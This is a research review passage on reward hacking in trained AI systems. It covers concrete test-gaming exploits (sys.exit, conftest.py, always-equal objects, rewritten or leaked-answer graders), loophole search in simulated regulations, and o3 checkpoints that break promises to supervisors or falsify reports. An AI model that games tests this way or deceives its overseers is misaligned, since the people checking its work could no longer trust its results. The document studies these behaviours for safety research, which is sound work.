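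The first word of an answer was an exception. After training on instruction following, the models' most likely first word for a mathematics answer was one that the two starting models had typically ranked about 14th and 18th, with average probabilities of 1.9 and 0.4 percent. An audit of a few thousand answers from the starting models would still have found such first words. But the first word strongly affects what follows, so making a rare one more likely can also make common some later steps that were previously rare.

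Training can also put routes out of reach. When Wei and colleagues trained one model on mathematics, its single-attempt success rate at following instructions rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. A later round of reward training would have had successes to reinforce on fewer prompts.

### Hide-and-seek

The best-known case of reward training moving a policy far from its starting behaviour in stages comes from OpenAI. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers had to stay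 still for the first 40 percent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents lost points for straying too far from the arena, but they earned none for touching objects.

| Strategy | Team | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training |
| Building a shelter from boxes and locking them in place | Hiders | After about 25 million games |
| Using a ramp to jump into the shelter | Seekers | After another 75 million |
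| Locking the ramps at the edge of the arena | Hiders | After another 10 million |
| Climbing onto a box from a locked ramp and riding it to the shelter | Seekers | After 380 million in total |
| Locking every box before building | Hiders | In response to the riding |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies after the locked ramps. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers predicted the chasing and the fort building but not that agents would ride on boxes, which they called box surfing. Agents can propel themselves even when they aren't on the ground, so an agent that grips the box beneath it carries the box along. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

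The scoring rule stayed the same, but the behaviour it rewarded changed as each team learned. A ramp is no use to a seeker while the hiders are running about in the open. Once the hiders shelter behind boxes, a seeker that happens to get over the top earns points that the other seekers miss, and training can reinforce that behaviour. Building shelters had itself become worthwhile only because the seekers had learned to chase. Each team's progress therefore closed the other team's old route and created the intermediate rewards that a designer would otherwise have had to write.

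Nobody counted how often untrained agents surfed, but surfing requires an agent to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box, grip it and steer it to the shelter. Agents that move at random would almost certainly never do all of this in an audit of 4,000 games, so the exploit was distant by that standard. Even seekers that could already use ramps needed roughly 270 million more games to learn to surf. The exploit is the best support so far for the third premise, provided that "search" means search by training.

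With the two smallest batch sizes, training never reached the stage of locking the ramps, and fewer strategies appeared when the arenas were less varied. Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for reaching unfamiliar situations instead of for hiding or seeking, but this was a poor substitute for training against an opponent. These agents moved boxes a lot when only the boxes' locations counted as part of the situation, but much less when the full state of the game counted.

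Baker and colleagues gave the finished hide-and-seek agents further training on five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three. When the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than the new agents and ended up with the same score, although they had spent millions of games building shelters. This is evidence against the fourth premise, since a system that pursued ends flexibly should have found a use for that skill. The evidence is modest, though, because the researchers reset the last layer of each network before the new training, which may have disrupted the skill.

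### Does reward training give language models new abilities?

With language models, researchers have argued mostly about routes to correct answers rather than exploits. But the update formula is the same for a correct solution and a trick that the grader accepts, so the dispute is relevant to both.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used *pass@k* to measure how many problems a model can solve. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt therefore has a 92 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

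"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts at each, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

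Training can raise a model's average accuracy while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could sometimes solve before. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. It scores 10 percent on pass@1 and almost 100 percent on pass@256. If training raises the success rate on the first problem to 90 percent and lowers it on the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 percent while pass@256 falls to 50 percent.

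Lucky guesses could inflate a starting model's score when it gets many attempts at each problem, so Yue and colleagues read some of its reasoning. The model had produced at least one sound argument for 24 of 25 very hard problems from a set of school mathematics questions. They conclude that reward training mostly makes a model sample its existing solutions more efficiently. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved problems that its starting version could not.

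This is strong evidence for the nearby-loophole reading, partly because the competition problems were not in the training data. Training could not have directly reinforced solutions to those problems, so any new solution would have had to come from skills practised elsewhere, and hardly any new solutions appeared. Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a route counts as "new" therefore depends on how many attempts the starting model gets, and they used budgets such as 128 and 1,024.

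In a February 2026 reply, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training can create an ability by making its parts more reliable. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30 percent of the time. It then solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. If training raises each step to 70 percent, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

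The study tested this on artificial algebra systems that the models could not have memorised, including one that encoded moves on a number line in a cipher and one based on a Rubik's cube. The models received rewards only for problems with a single operation and were then tested on problems with two to five. Of the problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent became solvable, which the study defined as a success rate of at least 12.5 percent. On those problems, the trained models' success rate averaged about 60 percent. The product of the single-step success rates also predicted success on the longer problems fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

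The eight-step exploit became common in much the same way, except that the rewards for single steps came from separate, easier problems. Training also made some of the Llama and Gemma models worse at operations they had previously mastered, while the Qwen models declined much less.

The disagreement is partly due to sample size, and both groups could be describing the same model correctly. If a model solves a problem in 0.24 percent of attempts, it has a 73 percent chance of producing no success in 128 attempts, so Wang and colleagues would usually count the problem as one the model couldn't solve. In 1,024 attempts, it has a 92 percent chance of at least one success, so Yue and colleagues would usually count the same problem as one the model could solve.

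Such composition may matter more for exploits than for algebra. Editing a test file takes steps such as finding the file, reading it and changing a line, all of which honest programming also requires. Rewarding honest work could therefore make an exploit much easier to carry out before any rollout has earned reward through it. But the policy would still have to choose to combine the steps on its own, whereas the algebra problems told the model which operations to combine.

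### A few decisions, or a few hundred

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what reward training changes within an answer. They ran a 4-billion-parameter model alongside its trained version on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice, and otherwise let the starting model write. The inserted tokens made up about 4 percent of the text.

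With tokens borrowed from the trained model, the starting model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 10.0 to 18.4 percent. The trained model's rate was 19.3 percent, so the borrowed tokens recovered about 90 percent of the gain. Forcing the starting model to open with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35 percent. But when the researchers made the starting model write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking its work, its success rate dropped to 4.5 percent, so the words helped only in the right places.

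The combined answers were long, so even 4 percent of their tokens amounted to many borrowed choices, and training may have moved the policy further than that percentage seems to suggest. On 19 problems that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, 38 combined answers succeeded, with about 240 borrowed choices each. None of these was the starting model's first choice at that point, so each had a probability of at most one half under that model. The chance that the starting model would have made all 240 is less than one in 10⁷².

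That number is misleading, mainly because it comes from comparing exact texts. About three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and the starting model could presumably have expressed many of the same arguments in other words. A sensible measure of distance would count only the choices that affect whether an answer succeeds, but nobody yet knows how to identify them reliably.

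With 256 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 61.6 percent and the trained model 61.4 percent, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. The combination of the two solved 67.5 percent, but only its lead over the trained model is statistically clear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that training created lines of reasoning the starting model lacked.

A small amount of outside help can do more than reward training alone. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reward training lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. They then sampled each problem 256 times to find those the model could barely solve or not solve at all, and fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them before starting reward training.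 After three rounds of this procedure, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models.

The teacher supplied the missing steps, so this shows that a few demonstrations can enable reward training to reach a route, not that reward alone would have found those steps. The few cheating solutions in the Countdown-Code data had a similar effect on an unwanted route.

### Loopholes in rules that keep changing

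Liu and colleagues built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated rule systems, to see whether reward training would find loopholes in them. Thirty-two are based on real regulations, such as those for airline tickets or drug patents, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 are invented but realistic, and the last 20 move those systems to fictional worlds.

The model read the rules and scoring criteria, then wrote a strategy in ordinary language. A second language model translated the strategy into actions, simulated the results and gave a score. After each round, the experimenters turned every successful exploit into a new rule, or patch, and added it to the prompt. Each run had ten rounds of six strategies, for a total of only 60 rollouts.

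The table shows the share of known loopholes that each method found with this budget. In repeated sampling, an untrained model generated all 60 strategies without the list of patches. In repeated prompting, the model received the growing list of patches, but its parameters stayed fixed. Evolutionary search combined and varied the best strategies found so far.

| Method | Historical | Realistic invented | Fictional |
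|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

On the historical rules, training found 7.5 percentage points more of the loopholes than repeated sampling did. The advantage was real but small, because the untrained model had already found more than half of them. Repeated sampling found 8.5 points more than training on the fictional rules.

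The model had probably read about many of the historical loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. For example, one strategy for airline tickets included buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, which many travellers know about. But memory cannot fully explain the advantage of training over repeated sampling, because training also did better on the realistic invented rules, which have no such history.

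We also do not know whether the additional loopholes were very unlikely under the starting policy. If the untrained model would describe a loophole in one answer out of a hundred, a sample of 60 answers would have a 55 percent chance of missing it. An audit of 4,000 answers might have found most or all of the loopholes found in training.

The reward also encouraged the model to look for new strategies. A strategy that violated a patch, such as a repeat of the exploit it covered, received nothing. A valid strategy received 0.5 points, or 1 point if its score beat the best so far, plus up to 1 point for its rank within its batch. An ordinary outcome reward gives a repeated success the same score as the first. SocioHack's reward, like the opponents in hide-and-seek, made repeating an old strategy less rewarding, so the results are weak evidence of what an unchanging outcome reward would do.

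The transfer result is more impressive. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the historical rules and tested it on the two invented sets at several points during training. At its best, it found over 15 percentage points more loopholes on each set than models trained directly on that set. This would also put it ahead of repeated sampling on the fictional rules. Choosing the best point after seeing the results overstates the model's performance somewhat, but the gap is large. Training seems to have strengthened some general skill at finding loopholes as well as the particular strategies it rewarded.

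Liu and colleagues also extended training from 10 rounds to 100 on five historical systems, with patches accumulating throughout. The model kept finding what they counted as new loopholes, between 12 and 65 per system. However, the highest-scoring strategy for airline tickets came from the first batch, and the one for credit cards came from the second. The best strategies for basketball salary rules and government procurement took 36 and 50 rounds to appear.

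Many of the later finds closely resembled earlier ones, so the count overstates how many were new. Liu and colleagues observed that later strategies often kept the mechanism of an earlier exploit and changed the wording to comply with the patch. The patches tended to prohibit the visible form of a strategy instead of repairing the rule that made it profitable. Blocking one exploit did in a sense lead training to another, which fits the search reading, but a reworded version of the same exploit is only slightly different from the original route.

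The variety of the samples mattered more than most attempts to restrain the model. On three of the historical systems, training found 70 percent of the known loopholes. Less random sampling reduced this to 57 percent, and more random sampling raised it to 80 percent. Penalising departures from the starting policy made almost no difference, perhaps because ten rounds of training change the policy too little for the penalty to matter.

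### When training settles for an early reward

If reward training searched widely, it should be able to move from a mediocre strategy to a much better one. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues into text and trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play them. In the boat race, models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow tile, and none of their rollouts included full laps.

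Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure of exploration: the models lock into an early rewarding strategy and never discover the better one. However, laps were better mainly by the hidden score. The back-and-forth loop earned about 22 points in training, while a much larger model that drove laps without any training on the task earned about 24, so the training reward gave the models little incentive to leave the loop.

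The result was similar in a second task, which penalised a shortcut only while a supervisor was present. The largest model's training score approached the maximum of about 40, while its hidden score was about 25. The model lost very little reward by keeping to its strategy, whether or not the designers approved of it.

The island task is much better evidence against wide search. The training score matched what the designers wanted, and the best strategy scored far higher than the one training found. An agent could earn about 45 points by walking to a goal, each move cost a point, and stepping into the water ended the game. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently because they misidentified it as the goal. Training reinforced this error because a short game that ended in the water lost fewer points than a long one spent wandering. The 14-billion-parameter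 model learned to reach the goal in one run, but not reliably across runs.

A dip in reward like this makes a route hard to reach. A model that stops heading for the water first loses reward by making more moves, and it gains only if it reaches the goal before the game ends. Training also compared only four rollouts at a time, so if one rollout in a hundred reached the goal, about 4 percent of groups would contain a success to reinforce.

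Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, but not every remedy on every task. Giving credit to individual moves instead of whole games made no difference on the island. In the supervisor task, prompts that encouraged exploration only made the model settle on the shortcut later, and letting it see more of its past moves did not help. A small bonus for randomness changed nothing in the tasks where training had gone wrong, and a bonus ten times larger made the models' output incoherent.

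They think the models explored so little because they were already competent. A language model can read the grid and head straight for whatever looks like a reward, so it rarely tries anything else. The hide-and-seek agents began without this habit and tried far more, over hundreds of millions of games. They also had opponents, who would have learned to counter any strategy that kept earning points. The island had no opponents to make walking into the water less attractive than it was at the start.

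## What trained policies do when the rewarded route is closed

The hide-and-seek agents found new strategies while training was still changing their parameters. But the fourth premise, that training leaves an outcome-directed disposition in the policy, is about what the policy does after training stops. The best-known argument against this kind of premise is based on how training updates work.

### Turner's argument about reward

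Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Those computations may have nothing to do with reward, and the policy need not observe or represent its reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network computes where the rubbish is and how to grip it, and training strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any computation aimed at the button, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to press it.

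Training that selects for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. Turner compared it to evolution, which selected for leaving descendants and produced people who mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward equally favours seeking anything that always comes with it. If the only way to earn reward is to reach a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward.

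Specification gaming matters to this debate because loopholes break that tie. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that a policy motivated only to pass correct tests earns less than one that will also satisfy faulty tests and please a biased grader. Training on flawed rewards should therefore favour motivations that follow the reward closely. But they also describe policies that could earn just as much without aiming at reward, such as a "kludge", a bundle of narrow motivations and habits that each suit one kind of training problem. Kludges do worse on unfamiliar problems, so varied training should weaken them, but a kludge may be enough if a developer uses only a few kinds of reward.

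Language models also differ from the robot because they have read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. A model may write in its reasoning that the tests check only the first value, and if a rewarded answer follows, training strengthens that reasoning along with the answer. In a follow-up, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner accepted this and said that reward-seeking now seemed more likely than it had in 2022. But Turner maintained that in almost all the reward hacking people had observed, models found unintended solutions, such as hard-coding the expected outputs, rather than interfering with the reward signal itself.

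Some commenters on the follow-up doubted that the difference matters much in practice. One thought that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 "wants" to solve the task, where solving it means something closer to what graders check than to what people intend. In this commenter's view, o3 does strange things to that end that training never rewarded.

The fourth premise doesn't require reward itself to be the goal. A robot that steers towards rubbish being in the bin, and fetches a shovel when its gripper breaks, is outcome-directed even if it isn't trying to get the button pressed. Turner expects training to produce agents somewhat like this. The premise could therefore be true even if Turner's argument is entirely right. But the argument does rule out inferring the premise from the training method alone. A later reviewer of Turner's essay likewise thinks it refutes those who treat reward as the goal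 by definition, while leaving open whether some policies pursue reward.

### What a habit would do, and what a goal would do

If a policy has learned to pass coding tests by exploiting a loophole and the designers then close it, what it does next depends on whether training continues and whether the policy can detect the change.

| What the experimenter does | A policy with only habits | An outcome-directed policy |
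|---|---|---|
| Closes A secretly, with the parameters frozen | Uses A | Uses A |
| Closes A visibly, with the parameters frozen | Uses A, or whatever else the new situation triggers | Tries another route, perhaps one it has never practised |
| Closes A and continues training | Drifts towards rewarded routes that it still samples | Also changes route, perhaps sooner |
| Makes passing the tests visibly worthless, with the parameters frozen | Uses A | Stops trying to pass |

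The two policies clearly differ only in the second and fourth rows, which correspond to the blocked passage and the devalued food in the rat experiments. Most experiments on reward hacking belong in the third row, where a policy that has only habits can look very resourceful.

Say the policy uses A in 40 percent of its attempts and exploit B in 2 percent, and tries to solve the problem honestly in the other 58 percent. B always earns 1 point, while honest attempts succeed 35 percent of the time. Once A stops working, the average reward is 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.35, or 0.223. The update formula then gives these expected pushes, per unit of step size:

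- exploit A: 0.40 × (0 − 0.223) = −0.089
- honest attempts: 0.58 × (0.35 − 0.223) = +0.074
- exploit B: 0.02 × (1 − 0.223) = +0.016

Honest attempts gain most at first because they are much more common than B. But the average reward rises as A disappears, and it passes 0.35 once A is less than about twice as common as B. Honest attempts then earn less than average and become less common, while B keeps growing until it takes over. The calculation involves no planning, but an observer could easily describe the result as a change of plan, because the policy loses its trick, returns to honest work for a while and then comes back with a new trick.

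Wu and Tang's *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports a very similar sequence. They trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their solutions. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but mostly with checks that their own solutions failed. After about ten steps they turned to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements, which cannot fail. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

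How long a model kept solving problems honestly depended heavily on how much reward it could earn that way, as expected from the arithmetic. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model never returned to hacking, but the other model, which solved fewer problems, still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, and lower limits shortened the honest phase.

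Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase improved the models' understanding of what passes a test, which led them to a better exploit. That may be true, but perhaps a few of the early rewrites already used print statements, and rewrites of this kind took 25 steps to become common. Counting the rewrites that used print statements in the first ten steps would help decide between the two explanations.

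### Closing two exploits out of three

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports the most direct experiment on closing loopholes during training. The main policy was a 14-billion-parameter coding model trained with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The model saw only the problem statement, and its reward was the share of tests its program passed in an incomplete test suite. A complete suite, not used in training, measured whether the program worked.

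The incomplete suite had three known loopholes. A program could return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, including the right answer. It could call sys.exit, a command that ends the program early, or supply a file called conftest.py, which the testing tool loads automatically and which can change how the tests run. Beigi and colleagues counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80 percent on the incomplete suite and less than 10 percent on the complete one.

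They also tested what the policy could recognise about its grader before it hacked often. At regular points in training, they showed it a fixed set of problems with solutions already written, some of them hacks. They asked it whether each solution was correct, whether a limited grader would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers. The policy's answers passed their threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting the grader's decision at step 47, and for explaining the exploit at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25 percent at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164.

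The answers somewhat predicted later hacking. Beigi and colleagues combined them into a recognition score, the share of hacks for which the policy did well on all three questions. When hacking was still below 5 percent but this score was high, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 37 percent. When the policy already hacked in 15 to 30 percent of its solutions but had a low score, the later rate was only 25 percent.

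One example suggests that a policy can exploit its grader before it recognises that it is doing so. At step 20 the policy sorted a list properly. At step 40 it returned an object that equals anything, and in its reasoning it treated this as a legitimate solution. By step 140 it acknowledged that the object did not sort the list, but it expected the tests to accept the object and submitted it anyway. The order of the three abilities may also partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since judging whether a program works is easier than explaining how a broken one could pass, and explaining a hack you are shown is easier than inventing it.

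At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40 percent, Beigi and colleagues copied the policy and continued training the copies with different rewards. They did not tell the policy about the change.

| Reward after step 180 | Hacking | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Rose towards 65% | 0.78 at the end |
| One loophole left open (three branches) | After 60 steps, the open exploit appeared in 61% (equal-to-anything object), 54% (conftest.py) or 49% (sys.exit) of solutions | Ability to explain the open exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use |
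| All three loopholes closed | No rate reported | 0.73 at the end |
| Complete test suite | Fell from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, then to 3% | 0.71 at the end |
| Random numbers | 4% to 7% | Fell to about 0.15 |
| Complete suite for 80 steps, then the original reward | Returned from 3% to 25% in 22 steps | Almost unchanged before the switch back |

The fall in hacking in the random branch is a little puzzling. A reward that does not depend on the solution favours no option in expectation, so hacking should have stayed near 40 percent on average. Perhaps the noisy updates damaged exploits, which have to be exact, more than they damaged ordinary code.

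### Whether the other exploits were already there

When Beigi and colleagues closed any two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to the one left open. They take this as evidence that the policy had learned something more adaptable than a set of memorised tricks. But these runs belong in the third row of the earlier table, because the rerouting happened over 60 steps of further training. What the rerouting shows about the policy depends heavily on how often each exploit already appeared at step 180.

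Beigi and colleagues report that 40 percent of solutions were hacks at step 180, but not how these divided among the three families. Their other figures allow a rough check. Hacking rose from 25 to 40 percent between steps 164 and 180, so its odds doubled in about 16 steps. If the odds of each open exploit kept doubling at that rate for the next 60 steps, the equal-to-anything object would have needed to start at about 10 percent of solutions, conftest.py at 8 percent and sys.exit at 7 percent. These total 25 percent, well within the 40 percent that were hacks. Ordinary amplification is therefore enough to explain the rerouting, provided that all three exploits were already fairly common.

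If one of the exploits had started at 0.1 percent instead, its odds would have needed to double about every six steps to reach 49 percent. Growth that fast would be harder to attribute to the usual pace of training, although closing the other loopholes also lowers the average reward, so training reinforces the remaining exploit more strongly. A breakdown of the hacks at step 180 would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

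Lyu and colleagues saw a comparable shift when they blocked a winning pattern, and there they had planted the alternatives themselves.

A fourth kind of exploit after all three loopholes were closed would have been much better evidence for a search, but Beigi and colleagues do not report one. They also give no hacking rate for that branch, so it is hard to know whether the policy went back to honest programming or settled for something in between. Exploits were still possible, because the test suite was incomplete and a wrong program could pass it. In the simulated rule systems of Liu and colleagues, exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward itself.

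In the branches with a single open loophole, the open exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of the hacks. Hacks of other kinds appeared in roughly 5 to 11 percent of all solutions. These may include faulty programs that happened to pass the incomplete tests, attempts at the closed exploits that got past the patches, or something new, but someone would have to read them to find out.

### The return in 22 steps

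The branch that went back to the original reward seems to give the strongest evidence of a lasting disposition. Training on the complete test suite had nearly eliminated hacking, but the hacking rate returned to 25 percent in 22 steps. Reaching that rate from the start of training had taken 164 steps, so Beigi and colleagues describe the return as 7.5 times as fast.

That comparison makes the rebound look unusually fast, because the policy resumed from a hacking rate of 3 percent and a high recognition score. The forecasts allow a fairer comparison. In the original training, policies that hacked less than 5 percent of the time and had a high recognition score reached an average hacking rate of 37 percent within 20 steps. So hacking grew about as quickly the first time, once the policy had a similar hacking rate and score.

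The rebound still shows developers that a low hacking rate alone does not mean the problem is solved. Eighty steps of accurate reward made the exploits rare but did not remove them, and rare exploits can recover if they are rewarded again. At a hacking rate of 3 percent, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain about eight hacks for training to reinforce.

### Information about the grader inside the policy

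Beigi and colleagues also intervened inside the network. For each of the three abilities, they compared the network's internal activity on examples where the policy scored high with its activity on examples where it scored low. The difference gives a direction in the space of possible activity, and they removed these directions while the policy worked on problems.

Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy, measured without the grader, hardly changed, from 61 to 59 percent, whereas removing a direction associated with successful coding lowered it to 44 percent. As a side effect of removing the three directions, the policy produced fewer programs that passed the weak tests and some of the complete ones, and more that simply failed.

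This is better evidence against a crude habit than the rerouting is, because a policy that blindly repeated a memorised string should not depend on information about correctness or about what a grader accepts. But a habit can also depend on recognising a situation. A policy might insert an exploit whenever it recognises a problem that the tests cover badly. Removing its ability to recognise such problems would then stop the exploit, even if the policy had no aim of passing.

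In some of the other models that Beigi and colleagues trained, better recognition of exploits also did not mean more frequent use of them. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, tuned to follow instructions, had the highest recognition score, 0.82, but hacked in 48 percent of its solutions, while the 14-billion-parameter policy scored 0.78 and hacked in 65 percent. The ability to recognise exploits seems to help a policy fool its grader, but something else affects how often it does so.

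A direct test of the fourth premise could have used the same policy at step 180. Researchers would freeze its parameters, state in the prompt that the testing tool now rejects objects that equal everything, and count what the policy submits on the next attempt. Further training could not then explain a switch to conftest.py. The result would still be ambiguous if the policy had often used conftest.py before, so the best test would close all three loopholes and open one that the policy had never encountered.

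### Taking away a leaked answer

Some experiments have come closer to this by changing the situation after training. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) placed the correct answer before each mathematics problem, disguised as the problem's ID number. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model until it earned more reward than a version trained without the leak. Then they removed the number or replaced it with a wrong one.

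The policy had learned to copy the number, and it failed in both cases. When Wang and colleagues cut its written reasoning short and forced an immediate answer, it could often already give the leaked answer, so it had not needed most of that reasoning, though the reasoning often looked plausible.

In another version, the grader accepted any negative number. Some policies worked through the problem in the ordinary way and then put a minus sign before the result. If someone repaired the grader without telling the policy, such a policy would presumably keep adding minus signs, making even its correct answers wrong.

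These results are weaker evidence of habit than they seem. A wrong ID number looks just like a right one, so even a policy whose goal was to be marked correct would have a reason to copy it. Such a policy would also have a reason to use the minus sign, which had always worked. Both cases belong in the first row of the table, where a habit and a goal predict the same behaviour.

Removing the number is more informative because the policy can observe that it is gone. An outcome-directed policy should then fall back on solving the problem. But a small model may be unable to solve it, in which case it will fail whether it is pursuing a goal or following a habit.

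It would help to restrict the test to problems that the same model could solve before reward training. If the model used to solve a problem half the time and now never does without the number, it has either lost the skill or stopped using it. Prompting it to work through the problem step by step could help distinguish the two possibilities. If the skill came back under prompting, the policy had another route and, like James's iron filings, did not take it.

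Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures in which only some problems contained the leak, and these models learned to exploit it where it existed. They chose their method according to what was available, but this need not mean they were more flexible. Training had rewarded them in both situations, so they could have acquired two habits, one for problems with a leaked answer and one for the rest.

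### Exploits the models had not practised

A policy that has learned only habits should be unable to exploit a new kind of loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested this with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The easiest was to insert a particular string as a comment. In one of the harder ones, the grader computed the expected outputs from the same inputs it passed to the submitted program, so the program could change those inputs to cases with known answers. The problem descriptions contained clues, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

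EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking through reward training, mainly with Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the settings, the mix of exploits and whether the models got feedback on a first attempt. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed grader's score and a secure grader's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

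The researchers then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. This test can show whether practice with some exploits carries over to different ones once the parameters are fixed. It cannot show that outcome rewards create a general disposition to hack, because the models were trained on examples of hacking rather than by reward.

| Fine-tuned model | New exploits found when asked to look | New exploits used when not asked |
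|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | About 35% | Below 5% |
| GPT-OSS, 20 billion parameters | About 35% | About 25% |

The two models were about equally able to find the new exploits, but only GPT-OSS often did so unprompted. Testing only what the models could do on request would not have revealed this difference. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen models learned so slowly from reward because they did not often find exploits unprompted, although it had not yet managed to train GPT-OSS to hack through reward for comparison.

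Narrow habits don't easily explain the result for GPT-OSS, because none of the 13 types had appeared in its training examples. Fine-tuning could instead have taught the model a broader habit of searching problem descriptions for hints about the grader, which would help with many kinds of loophole. EleutherAI also found that fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at using exploits they could already find when asked. There were a few exceptions, such as replacing functionality with a mock version, which two of the models found only after fine-tuning.

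A habit becomes harder to distinguish from a goal here, because a habit of checking what the grader accepts, and then doing that, would cope with many closed routes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the post by Mallen and Shlegeris, says the remaining difference is how far the behaviour extends to new situations. A kludge tuned to the training problems is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently, whereas a capable policy that pursues reward would have a reason to find one.

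### Changing what a model believes the grader rewards

An experimenter can also change which outcome appears to be rewarded, instead of closing a route. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with saved copies of o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. These were unfinished versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released.

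Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of made-up articles, memos and manuals in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For a second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents described each party's preferences but avoided describing how AI models respond, so that the copies could not simply imitate a described behaviour. If the copies act differently, their beliefs about the two parties must be affecting what they do.

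In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late copy broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the first condition, so most of the effect came from telling it that honesty would be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report.

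The late copy had presumably earned reward by completing tasks thousands of times, yet it stopped breaking its promise once it believed the grader preferred honesty. A habit of finishing the task by any means would not have disappeared so easily. This is close to the devaluation test, and the late copy passed it much more clearly than the early one.

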